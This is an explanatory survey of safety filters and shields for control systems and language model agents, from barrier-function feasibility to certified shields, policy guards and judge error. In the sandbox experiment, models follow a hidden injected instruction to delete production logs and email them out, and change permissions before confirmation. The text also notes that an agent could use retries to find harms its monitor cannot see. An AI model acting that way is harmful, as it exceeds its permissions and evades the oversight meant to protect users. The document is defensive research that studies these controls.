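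A barrier function is valid only if every state in its set has an available action, but definitions differ on which actions count as available. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes actuator limits in the definition, so the filter's quadratic program always has a solution under some regularity conditions. Other definitions let the input take any value, so a function can satisfy them and still require more force than the motors can deliver.

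Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give an example. An object moves along a line, and the controller sets its acceleration to anything between −2 and 2. One of five rules requires

position + velocity + 1 ≥ 0.

At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the sum is 0.2, so the object obeys the rule. But the barrier condition requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, and the program has no solution. Accelerating at 2 until the object stops would be safe, because the sum falls to 0.04 before rising again and the object stays within all five limits. The barrier condition excludes this action because it limits how fast the margin may shrink.

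At velocity −3, the sum is exactly zero and falls even at full acceleration. Retuning the filter can't help, because the tuning parameter multiplies the margin, which is zero. For a class of linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive an exact test that distinguishes conflicts that tuning can remove from those that need a redesign.

### Safe actions that the filter can't verify

A provably safe filter permits only actions it can verify as safe. Krasowski and colleagues point out that these are a subset of the safe actions, so the filter never permits an unsafe action but may refuse a safe one. The set of verified actions can therefore be empty even when safe actions exist.

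To avoid this, the filter has to follow a rule about what it verifies:

An action is verified only if no state that can follow it is a failure and every such state has a verified action of its own.

The guarantee then follows by the same induction as for a fallback controller. If the starting state has a verified action and the filter runs only verified actions, every later state also has a verified action, and none is a failure. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. A filter that checks only the first condition is myopic. If the task has a fixed end, the last state only has to satisfy the first condition, because no action follows it.

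The rule refers to itself, so a filter needs a way to establish that it holds without looking ahead forever. Predictive filters do this by reusing their last plan. The filter described earlier simulates four clean-ups and requires them to bring the disk to 50 or below. At d = 64 it permits a compressed copy, since the disk would go to 74 and then to 68, 62, 56 and 50. One step later, the disk is at 74 and the filter needs a new plan. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter can use the remaining clean-ups from the old plan and add another at the end, when the disk is already in the set known to be safe.

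The argument assumes that the disk actually reaches 74. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that an unexpected disturbance can leave such a filter without a solution just when the system most needs one. If the other programs add 15 points during the copy instead of 4, the disk ends up at 85. One clean-up would bring it to 79 and four more only to 55, so the filter can't verify any action, even though clean-up is safe at 85.

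Krasowski and colleagues describe a simple backup for this case, which is to keep following the previous plan until the program has a solution again. Here it works at once. The first clean-up takes the disk to 79, and from there the filter can verify the next one. (A filter with a learned judge can also end up refusing everything, if its designers calibrate it too strictly.)

### Rules that conflict

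Now suppose that clean-up frees space by deleting audit logs, and someone adds a rule against deleting them. The agent can prevent an overflow for ever by cleaning up, or keep the logs for ever by never cleaning up. It can't do both, because every action except clean-up adds at least 4 points, which means that even an empty disk overflows after 26 halts.

The shield algorithm would detect this before deployment. Without clean-up, each pass removes another 4 points from the top of the safe set. The 26th pass removes the last level and leaves the set empty, so no shield exists. A filter that only checks whether some action obeys both rules at the next step would not detect the problem until the disk was above 96, because the agent can halt at any lower level.

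Control theorists have studied when several barrier conditions can hold together. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call conditions compatible at a state if a single choice of inputs satisfies all of them. They consider systems that must keep each of several outputs between a lower and an upper limit. If there are as many inputs as outputs, and the inputs can move each output independently, the conditions are always compatible. But this result assumes that the inputs have no limits.

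It also doesn't cover systems with more outputs than controls. Mousavi and colleagues simulate an aircraft that has to limit its roll rate, sideslip and sideways load using only ailerons and rudder. In their model, the sideslip and load limits both constrain the rudder command, so they could require incompatible settings. Leaving out a limit can avoid this conflict, but a filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Mousavi and colleagues' filter for all three limits kept the load to 0.00771 g.

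The disk example shows that testing each rule separately isn't enough. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) presents a method that lets engineers design a barrier for each rule independently, but adds a step to ensure the system can stay inside the combined set. The optimisation program with all the barriers then always has a solution, even with limits on the inputs.

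### Permitted actions but no progress

A filter can also get stuck when plenty of safe actions remain. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a round obstacle, and its controller always proposes driving straight at the goal. If the obstacle's centre is exactly on the line between the robot and the goal, the robot reaches the obstacle's edge with a proposed velocity that points directly into it. The filter replaces this with the closest safe velocity, which is zero, so the robot stops for good, although it could have driven sideways.

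Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that resting points like this can be stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small push. This can happen even in a linear system with a single convex unsafe region. The resting point behind the round obstacle is unstable. If the robot is slightly off the line, the sideways part of its proposed velocity carries it around the obstacle. In the pocket of a U-shaped obstacle, the sideways part would instead push the robot back towards the middle.

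Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that these unwanted resting points always lie on the edge of the safe set, and that their location doesn't depend on which barrier function the engineer picks for that set. For systems with two state variables, a bounded obstacle always produces an odd number of them, so there is at least one. They also give an example with a non-convex obstacle where some of the resting points are stable for every controller that would reach the goal without the filter. Filtered systems can also cycle or drift away without limit. The disk agent was in such a cycle when it alternated for ever between halting and cleaning up without copying another file.

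The problem comes from the combination of controller and filter, so designing them together can help. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, adjusted a controller and the filter's parameters according to how well the filtered system reached its goal. In simulated obstacle courses, this could remove the stable resting points while keeping the system safe. When the safe region has a hole, an unstable resting point is unavoidable for topological reasons, but a robot rarely stays there because any small disturbance moves it away.

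### Slack variables

The most common remedy for an empty set is to let the filter break a rule by some amount s, called slack, and to charge a penalty for it. For the robot that approaches a wall and proposes 6 metres per second, the program becomes

minimise ½(a − 6)² + p·s subject to a ≤ 0.5h + s and s ≥ 0.

This always has a solution, but it enforces the speed limit only if the penalty p is large enough. At 4 metres from the wall, the permitted speed is 2 metres per second. With p = 1, the filter lets the robot drive at 5 metres per second, even though it could have slowed down. Enforcing the limit requires p to be at least 4 at this distance and at least 6 at the wall.

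In general, nobody knows in advance which state needs the largest penalty. *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control* (2024) estimates the penalty needed at a sample of starting states and uses the largest value. Wherever the strict program has a solution, the softened program then gives the same one, unless some state outside the sample needs a higher penalty.

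Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a two-stage method that avoids this trade-off. At each step, the filter first computes the least slack that makes a plan possible, then picks the action closest to the proposal that needs no more slack than that. So it never breaks a limit unnecessarily, but it may never bring the system back to where the strict filter works. Wabersich and Zeilinger fix this by tightening the limits along the plan and adding a barrier function at its end. They prove that the slack then shrinks from step to step until the system returns, provided the model is right from then on and the system hasn't gone too far.

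None of this helps at d = 98. With slack, the filter would choose to halt, because that overflows the disk by 2 points rather than 8 or 22, but the disk still overflows. Slack makes most sense when a small violation does less harm than a large one, as when a car crosses a lane marking by 10 centimetres. Many tool calls aren't like this, since an agent either sends a confidential email or doesn't.

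### Ranking the rules

When rules conflict, designers can decide which to relax. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) does this by weighting each rule's slack separately, so that breaking a more important rule incurs a larger penalty. A large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh that penalty.

When no action satisfies every rule, a strict ranking determines which rules to relax first. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) allow no violation of the top rule and keep violations of lower rules small, in order of importance. They tested this on a four-legged robot that had to walk through regions with different levels of danger. The robot's behaviour was still sensitive to the weights on the lower rules, so they added a sampling method to choose those weights. *Proactive Hierarchical Control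 Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) compares ranked and unranked filters on a robot arm with three obstacles. The arm sometimes touched the more important obstacles with the unranked filter, but never touched the most important one with the ranked filter.

Traffic rules are well suited to ranking. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), avoiding collisions ranks above keeping a distance from the car in front, which ranks above driving at a minimum speed. If the car can't obey every rule, the method relaxes them step by step according to their priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also allows pairs of rules with no order between them, and in its example both unordered rules outrank others. Leaving them unordered may be more honest than forcing a complete ranking,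 but it doesn't settle what the car should do when they conflict.

In the disk example, suppose that preventing an overflow ranks above keeping the logs. The filter then permits clean-up only when nothing else keeps the disk in the safe set, which is when d is above 86. This prevents the overflow but loses the logs. It also lets an agent trying to delete logs get permission by copying files and halting until d passes 86. If keeping the logs ranks first, they survive and the disk eventually overflows.

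Another way to relax the rules is to change what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents that others cause. By that standard, halting would always be acceptable in the disk example, because other programs fill the disk. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't stop users from losing the use of their disk.

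### Intervening earlier

Slack and rankings determine what to give up once no permitted action is left. A designer can instead restrict the system's freedom beforehand. Mousavi and colleagues repair their example this way. Their original design let the object approach a wall at a speed numerically equal to its distance from the wall or lower, and they halve that limit. At position 2, the object is 3 units from the wall, so the new limit is 1.5 and the state with speed 2.8 is no longer allowed. They prove that the program has a solution at every state in the smaller set of allowed states, and that the filtered system never leaves this set. However, the object has to move more slowly near the wall.

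Earlier intervention can compensate for a poor barrier function. With h = 100 − d and γ = 0.25, the filter permits a halt only up to d = 84. Halting then takes d to 88 at most, where clean-up still works, so an agent that starts at 90 or below never gets stuck. But the agent can make compressed copies only up to d = 60, although they would be safe up to 80, and uncompressed copies only up to d = 4. A designer who had worked out the safe set could have avoided almost all of this restriction.

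Intervening earlier doesn't resolve the conflict over the audit logs, because no smaller set is safe either. The only solution is to change the environment or the actions available to the agent, for example by letting it move old logs to another disk.

### Always permitting a halt

The simplest remedy is to include halting in every list of permitted actions, so that the list is never empty. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* does this, assuming that a halt hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. Its model therefore doesn't cover what happens after a halt.

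What happens next still matters for the disk. If halting only means that the agent waits for a step, it can doom the disk, as it does at d = 88. If halting hands over to a human who needs k steps to free some space, the disk fills by 4 points at each of them, so the halt is safe only if

d + 4k ≤ 100.

If the human takes two steps, halting is safe up to d = 92, slightly beyond what the agent could manage by itself. If the human takes five, halting is safe only up to d = 80.

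So a halt needs the same check as any other fallback, and the filter should permit an action only if halting afterwards would be safe. With the slower human and no clean-up, this forbids uncompressed copies above d = 56 and compressed ones above d = 70. The check requires knowing how long the human takes and what the rest of the system does in the meantime. Both are easy to state for this disk but may not be for a real agent.

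## Describing tool calls so that a filter can check them

The disk example came with a complete description. One number gave the state, each of the four actions had a known effect, and failure meant going above 100. A language model agent comes with nothing of the kind. It has a transcript that grows at every step and tools that accept almost any text. Before engineers can compute a shield for it, they have to write down

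- a state description that is short but contains everything that matters for safety,
- a finite list of action types,
- what each type of action can lead to from each state, and
- which states count as harm.

Much of this comes from physics for a robot, but engineers have to choose it for a software agent. Any guarantee they then prove depends on how good those choices are.

### Sorting calls into types

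The text of a command is a poor basis for classifying actions. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, points out that the same act, such as publishing data outside a company, can appear as a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a change of session state in a third. A rule written for one form would miss the others. Wang therefore attaches a fixed list of facts to every proposed action, including who owns the destination, whether it is public, which account the agent is using, whether the data is sensitive and whether anyone can reverse the action. In Wang's own test on 96 traces from four kinds of agent software, removing these facts led to worse decisions about what to allow, review or block.

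An action type can combine the name of a tool with the facts about its arguments that matter. An email tool, for example, might become three types: sending to a colleague, sending outside the company, and sending outside with an attachment. Baheri and Wei explain in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* that the state description must include whatever the action type leaves out. If "delete" is a single type, for instance, the state has to record whether the agent is inside a protected directory.

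### Minimal intervention without a distance

Sorting tool calls into types makes them countable but doesn't define how far apart they are, so a filter can't run the nearest safe action unless someone first defines "nearest" for the application.

Within a single tool, a filter can sometimes replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for agents that have to follow a company manual. In its example, a travel policy allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. When an agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, the shield blocks the call and uses a constraint solver to suggest arguments that the policy permits, such as economy class. This correction seems small because the traveller still gets the trip, but the rule doesn't require corrections to be small. Switching to a different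 route on which business class is allowed would also satisfy the rule, but it would be useless to the traveller.

Another approach compares the consequences of actions without measuring how far apart they are. *SiLR* (2026), on agents that control power grids, simulates each proposed call before it runs and compares the violations on each branch of the network. It uses a product order, in which one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every branch. This avoids having to decide how much overload on one line is worth a given relief on another, but it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

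For most tool calls, the remaining task is to forbid as few useful actions as possible. A plain count of forbidden actions is a bad measure of this because it treats all actions as equally useful. Suppose an agent starts in the corner of a grid with a hazard in the middle. Forbidding only the few moves that lead out of the corner would keep it perfectly safe, but it could never go anywhere. Baheri and Wei therefore weight each action by how often a competent agent would use it in each state, so someone also has to describe what the agent is for.

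### Reducing the transcript to a few facts

Baheri and Wei use predicate abstraction, which describes the state with a short list of yes-or-no facts called predicates. Examples are "the agent can write files", "the agent is in a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has run". Ten predicates give at most 1,024 states, however long the transcript becomes.

The method makes four assumptions about the result:

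- **Markov assumption.** Given the predicates and the action, the rest of the transcript carries no further information about the next state.
- **Irreversible harm.** A harmful state is absorbing, which means that the system never leaves it.
- **Safe halt.** From every state that isn't already harmful, the agent can halt, and halting ends the task safely.
- **Independence from the agent.** The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

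The Markov assumption is the most demanding. Suppose an engineer described the disk with the single predicate "at most 90% full". An uncompressed copy could take the disk from 50% to 74% full, where the predicate still holds, or from 70% to 94%, where it doesn't. The filter can't predict the next state from the predicate alone, because that state depends on exactly how full the disk is, and therefore on how many copies the agent has already made.

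Treating harm as absorbing simplifies the mathematics. Since the system can't leave a harmful state, the chance that it is in one at the end of the task equals the chance that it ever reached one. This treatment also fits the cases that matter most, such as a wired payment. Assuming that the environment responds the same way to every agent is reasonable for a file system, which carries out the same deletion for anyone with the same permissions. That assumption excludes environments that adapt to the agent, such as a person who trusts one assistant more than another. The assumption that halting is safe doesn't hold for the disk, which can overflow while a human takes over.

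### A bound for every agent behind the shield

The shield itself is a table. For each state it lists the permitted actions, and halt is always among them. Suppose for now that the engineer knows P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the greatest chance of harm within k steps that any agent could produce from s while using only permitted actions. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has halted. For every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

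Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. At each state, the calculation picks the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. Under the Markov assumption, an agent that remembers the whole transcript or acts at random can't do worse than this. That is why the calculation covers every agent, including a language model whose workings nobody understands.

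In practice, nobody knows P. Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs of past runs, and then allow for error by putting a confidence set around each estimate. The set contains every distribution over the possible next states whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) ).

Here n₀ is the number of logged results used for that state and action, m is the number of possible next states (at least two), R is the number of state–action pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets does not contain the truth.

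For example, with 100 such pairs, two possible results, δ = 0.05 and 4,000 logged results, β is about 0.064. Any probability added to one result has to come from the other, so at most half of β can move towards the harmful one. If the call led to harm in 1% of the logs, the calculation uses a harm probability of 4.2%. With 400 logged results, it would use 11.2%.

An agent's choices depend on what it has already seen, which affects how its logs can be used. If an agent gives up on a tool as soon as it fails, the number of logged uses depends on their results, and the usual formula for a sample of fixed size no longer applies. Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing n₀ before they look at any logs and using only the first n₀ results for each pair. If a pair has fewer than n₀, the calculation assumes the worst result on the engineer's list of possible results.

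That rule lets the method handle dangers that have never occurred. If no log contains a deletion in some state, and the list includes harm as a possible result of a deletion there, the calculation treats the harm as certain. But the engineer has to list every possible result, because leaving one out breaks the guarantee, and the shield can't catch a hazard the engineer didn't think of. Listing extra results is always safe and only makes the bound looser.

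The final calculation repeats the earlier recursion and takes the worst case over the confidence sets as well as over the permitted actions. If V̄ is the result, T the length of the task and s₀ its starting state, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs,

chance of harm within T steps ≤ V̄_T(s₀) for every agent behind the shield.

A company could therefore replace its language model without recalculating anything, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. Earlier shields for uncertain environments, including Hamel-De le Court and colleagues', also cover every agent that obeys them. The new contribution is that ordinary logs are enough, without a simulator to supply more samples.

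### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only halt always meets the limit on risk, because the agent stops at once and the bound is therefore zero. It is harder to find a shield that permits much more and still meets the limit, and checking every combination of forbidden actions would take far too long.

Baheri and Wei use a greedy method. It starts by permitting everything, then repeats these steps until the bound is within the limit ε:

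1. Find the actions that the worst permitted agent would take.
2. For each one, calculate what the bound would be if the shield forbade it.
3. If forbidding one of them would meet the limit, choose the one that leaves the bound highest, since it restricts the agent least. Otherwise, choose the one that reduces risk most for each unit of usefulness lost.

Where possible, the method avoids removals that would make the agent's goal unreachable. It always finishes, because each round forbids one more action, and if it doesn't stop earlier it ends at the halt-only shield. It doesn't always find the best shield, and Baheri and Wei don't claim it does.

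The method measures usefulness using a reference policy that pursues the task, so forbidding an action that this policy never takes barely lowers measured usefulness. This works well on a grid, where the method blocks the hazard and leaves a route around it. It may work less well for a general-purpose agent, whose users will ask for things that the reference policy never did.

The grid had 49 cells, each move had a 16% chance of slipping, and the risk over 16 steps was limited to 10%. The method used 12,000 logged episodes to produce a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. Because Baheri and Wei built the grid, they could also calculate the true worst-case risk, which was 0.9%. They repeated the process with 100 fresh sets of logs, and the true risk stayed below both the certified risk and the limit every time.

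However, this caution led the shield to forbid about half of the available combinations of state and action. It would have forbidden only about a quarter if the method could have used all the logged results.

### Seven agents in a file-system sandbox

The second test is closer to real use. An agent has to make an authorised change to a production file, and it must get confirmation first. It can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Each read has a 50% chance of obtaining confirmation. The state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has already made a destructive call.

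The agent can cause harm in two ways. It can change permissions in production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete something outside production and then send a message. Baheri and Wei built the shield from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either, so the logs contained no examples of harm.

Baheri and Wei compared their shield with others built from the same logs. One treated the estimated probabilities as exact. Since the logs contained no harm, it certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. Another forbade any combination of state and action that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs. It was safe, but it forbade 80.2% of the 96 available combinations. Their shield was equally safe and forbade 4.2%, or about four combinations.

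They then tested the shield with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model family from 2024, each at two levels of randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven agents, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of each agent's episodes, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could propose another, but a fourth blocked call in a row ended the episode.

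None of the seven caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes with the shield on. Without it, the worst caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes. The table gives the results for the scripted agent and for the models with randomness turned off.

| Agent | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
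| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle-sized model did much better with the shield than without it. Left alone, it usually changed permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the model could try again, it went back to get the confirmation. A filter that halted at the first refusal would have been just as safe, but the model would never have had the chance to correct itself. (A more capable agent could use the same second chance to look for a harm that the predicates don't describe.)

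The shield helped the largest model in a different way. That model caused harm only when a file contained the hidden instruction, which it followed to the end in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the deletion in all 39, and the model's success rate didn't change. The smallest model always began with the forbidden change of permissions and never completed the task. A shield can stop an agent this incompetent from doing damage without making it any better at the task.

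Zero harmful episodes out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2% for each agent, at 95% confidence. The set-up has more serious limits. The models are small and far weaker than the agents companies now deploy, and the sandbox has six actions and tasks of at most ten steps. Baheri and Wei also wrote the sandbox and defined harm through the same few facts that the shield tracks. The experiment therefore shows that the shield enforces its definition of harm against agents that behave badly, but it couldn't have shown whether that definition was good.

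### Testing the predicates

Logs can provide some evidence about the Markov assumption. If it holds, the previous state should make no difference to what follows a given state and action. Baheri and Wei tested this for every state–action pair with enough data. In the sandbox, none of the 15 pairs showed a significant difference.

They then deleted the predicate that records confirmation and reran the test. This time, 4 of the 7 testable pairs failed. Without that predicate, the state no longer shows whether the agent has permission to proceed, so what follows a call depends on earlier events. An engineer could easily leave the predicate out by mistake, and the test detected its absence.

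A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The test covers only the pairs that appear in the logs, so it can't check dangerous actions that a competent agent never takes. It also looks back only one step. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well as the previous state, the data became so sparse that only 2 of the 7 pairs failed, although the predicate was still missing.

The bound can tolerate some dependence on history, but not much. If the probabilities for a given state and action vary by up to η with the earlier transcript, measured by total absolute difference, the bound can grow by up to

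½ · T · η.

For the sandbox's ten steps, η must be at most 0.01 to keep this addition within the 5% limit. The largest difference measured in the sandbox was 0.08, and shuffled data with no real dependence could produce differences of about 0.20. So a violation could be large enough to make the certificate useless but still far too small for the test to detect. Justifying the Markov assumption therefore depends mainly on knowing how the tools work.

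### Rule languages and policy guards

Most guards for language model agents require less preparation than this and guarantee less. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. The checks are ordinary program functions that can use the user's request, the current state, the proposed action and the history.

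These rules can work well when the last step is the dangerous one. In one test, a household robot was told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rule let it fetch the water and find the laptop, then stopped it from pouring. Across ten categories of hazard, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions with the rules on, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, wrote the robot's rules instead, those rules caught 71% of the hazards.

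Rules in the language do not automatically predict violations. If a rule limits how long the robot may be out of the kitchen while the stove is on, a check on that limit alone will trigger only once the time is up. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) address this in *ProbGuard*, first released as Pro2Guard, by predicting violations. Like Baheri and Wei, they describe the state with predicates, but they learn how often the agent moves between each pair of states. The monitor steps in when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

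This model doesn't separate the agent's choices from the environment's responses. In the stove example, the 16.85% probability that the agent turns the stove on reflects the behaviour of the agent that produced the traces. A different agent could behave differently, so the estimates would need new traces, whereas Baheri and Wei's bound assumes worst-case behaviour by the agent. *ProbGuard* derives a bound on the error of its estimates, but for household tasks that bound requires between 530 and 100,000 traces, and the experiments used 30.

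The monitor was still useful. Without it, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Halting the agent at a strict threshold cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold instead cut unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. As in the sandbox, an agent that could try again got more work done, but it may ignore the warning.

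Anand and colleagues describe a shield that looks ahead, as a classical shield does. Language models translate the company manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns the formulas into a game and finds the calls after which the agent could no longer comply. The shield also tells the agent which calls would make progress, because agents that receive only refusals often keep repeating the blocked call. Another language model has to translate the task and any free-text results into the formal terms the game uses, for example by deciding whether a trip is urgent. The logic is exact, but the labels it uses may be wrong. Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that their translation process doesn't prove that the formal rules capture the manual.

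*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) relies even more on models. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, and models and other tools determine which predicates are true at each step. Each rule has a learned weight. The guard scores how well the situation fits the weighted rules, once with the action and once without it, and allows the action if the first score minus the second is at least a chosen threshold. The idea comes from control barrier functions, but the condition does not ensure that a safe action will be available at the next step.

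ShieldAgent judged about 91% of test cases correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe ones. It had a more modest effect on a working web agent, raising the share of completed tasks that complied with policy from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab.

| Guard | What it uses as the state | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's shield | Predicates that engineers choose | A limit on the chance of harm for any agent, at a chosen confidence, if the assumptions hold |
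| MENTOR | The formal requirements still to be met, based on labels from a language model | Compliance with the formal safety rules, if the labels and the model of the tools are right |
| AgentSpec | The request, state, action and history, as far as each check uses them | The chosen response whenever a rule applies |
| ProbGuard | Predicates, in a model learned from the agent's own traces | A limit on the error of its risk estimates, given far more traces than the experiments used |
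| ShieldAgent | Truth values that models and tools assign | None, only measured accuracy |

The names of these systems can mislead. ShieldAgent runs formal verification code, but only after a model has decided what is true. AgentSpec has no theorem about harm, but it may be all a designer needs for a rule as simple as "confirm transfers to strangers".

### Cheaper proofs and the definition of harm

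Proving properties of the filter's own code has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover crashes at particular entry points, for inputs under 64 MB and within a model of the processor and operating system.

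Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model formalise the toolkit that developers use to build agents on Claude. This produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. An engineer could use the same methods to prove that no tool call can bypass the filter, or that the filter's code permits exactly the actions in the shield's table. These proofs matter because even a correct table doesn't help if a bug lets calls run unchecked.

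Machine-checked proofs don't show that the table is right. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions. Wayne, who teaches formal methods, makes the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026): "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". In the sandbox, harm means certain sequences of permission changes, writes, deletions and messages. If an agent found a way to leak a file just by reading it, a machine-checked filter would let it through even though the proof was correct.

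## What a filter can promise when its judge makes mistakes

The shield for the file-system sandbox relied on facts a program can look up, such as whether the agent has write access. Other rules depend on facts that are harder to check, such as whether an email contains personal data or whether the user really agreed to a deletion. Most deployed filters leave such questions to a judge, which is a classifier or language model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule. Judges make mistakes, which limits what the filter can guarantee.

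Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out those limits. The running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules:

- never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list,
- never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and
- send nothing after the user revokes access.

Only the rule about personal data needs a judge. A filter can check the limit on transfers by keeping a running total for each recipient, and the rule about revoked access with a single yes-or-no flag.

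### Rules that a filter can enforce

Suppose for now that the judge is always right. Ray asks which rules a filter could then enforce perfectly, meaning that no run breaks the rule and the filter never interferes with a run that would have obeyed it. The filter must decide on each action before the agent takes it, and can't undo an action it has permitted.

Ray proves that such a filter can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. For example, a daily limit is breached the moment a transfer exceeds it. The filter keeps a record of past actions and refuses exactly the new actions that would cause a breach, provided its memory can hold the record the rule requires.

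"Every payment is eventually confirmed" isn't a safety property, because there is never a moment at which the rule is broken; the confirmation could always come next. If the filter permits a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but if the filter blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Some older software monitors avoid this problem by holding an action back and releasing it later, but Ray's filter has to decide at once.

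A designer can often substitute a similar rule that is a safety property. For example, a filter can enforce "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed, but it can't make the agent send the confirmation.

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the world, so doing nothing never breaks a rule and the filter always has a permitted action. This assumption is reasonable for spending limits but not for the disk, which fills up while the agent waits.

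Even with a perfect judge, a set of rules can be hard to analyse. Ray considers the basic question of whether a given set of rules could ever forbid anything. An algorithm can answer this for a class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending caps, quotas and revoked access. If the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can answer it in every case, because such rules can simulate any computer program.

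Exact enforcement works well in practice for rules that a program can check. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses 45 rules for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents built on five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the filter and none with it.

However, these rules covered only the part of each company's policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. They also relied on a separate model to read the conversation and decide whether the customer had confirmed an action, and it sometimes got this wrong. As with the labels in MENTOR, proofs about the filter don't rule out such mistakes.

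### Misses and false blocks

Now suppose the judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the filter blocks the action if the score is at least a threshold θ. It can make two kinds of mistake:

miss rate β = probability that score < θ, given that the action breaks the rule

false-block rate α = probability that score ≥ θ, given that the action obeys the rule

Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false blocks. The ROC curve shows the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

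A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows how to reach this curve. Suppose 10% of violations and 1% of compliant actions contain a certain pattern. Blocking everything with that pattern cuts the miss rate by 10 points and adds 1 point to the false-block rate. If another pattern occurs in 10% of violations and 20% of compliant actions, blocking it cuts the miss rate by the same amount but adds 20 points to the false-block rate. The best filter therefore starts with the patterns that are most common among violations relative to compliant actions, and continues down the list until the miss rate is low enough.

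Ray points out that no other way of using the same information can get below the curve, including combining several judges that all read the same text. To do better, the filter needs more information.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 coding tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A judge that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart, so it should block about the same share of safe commands as dangerous ones.

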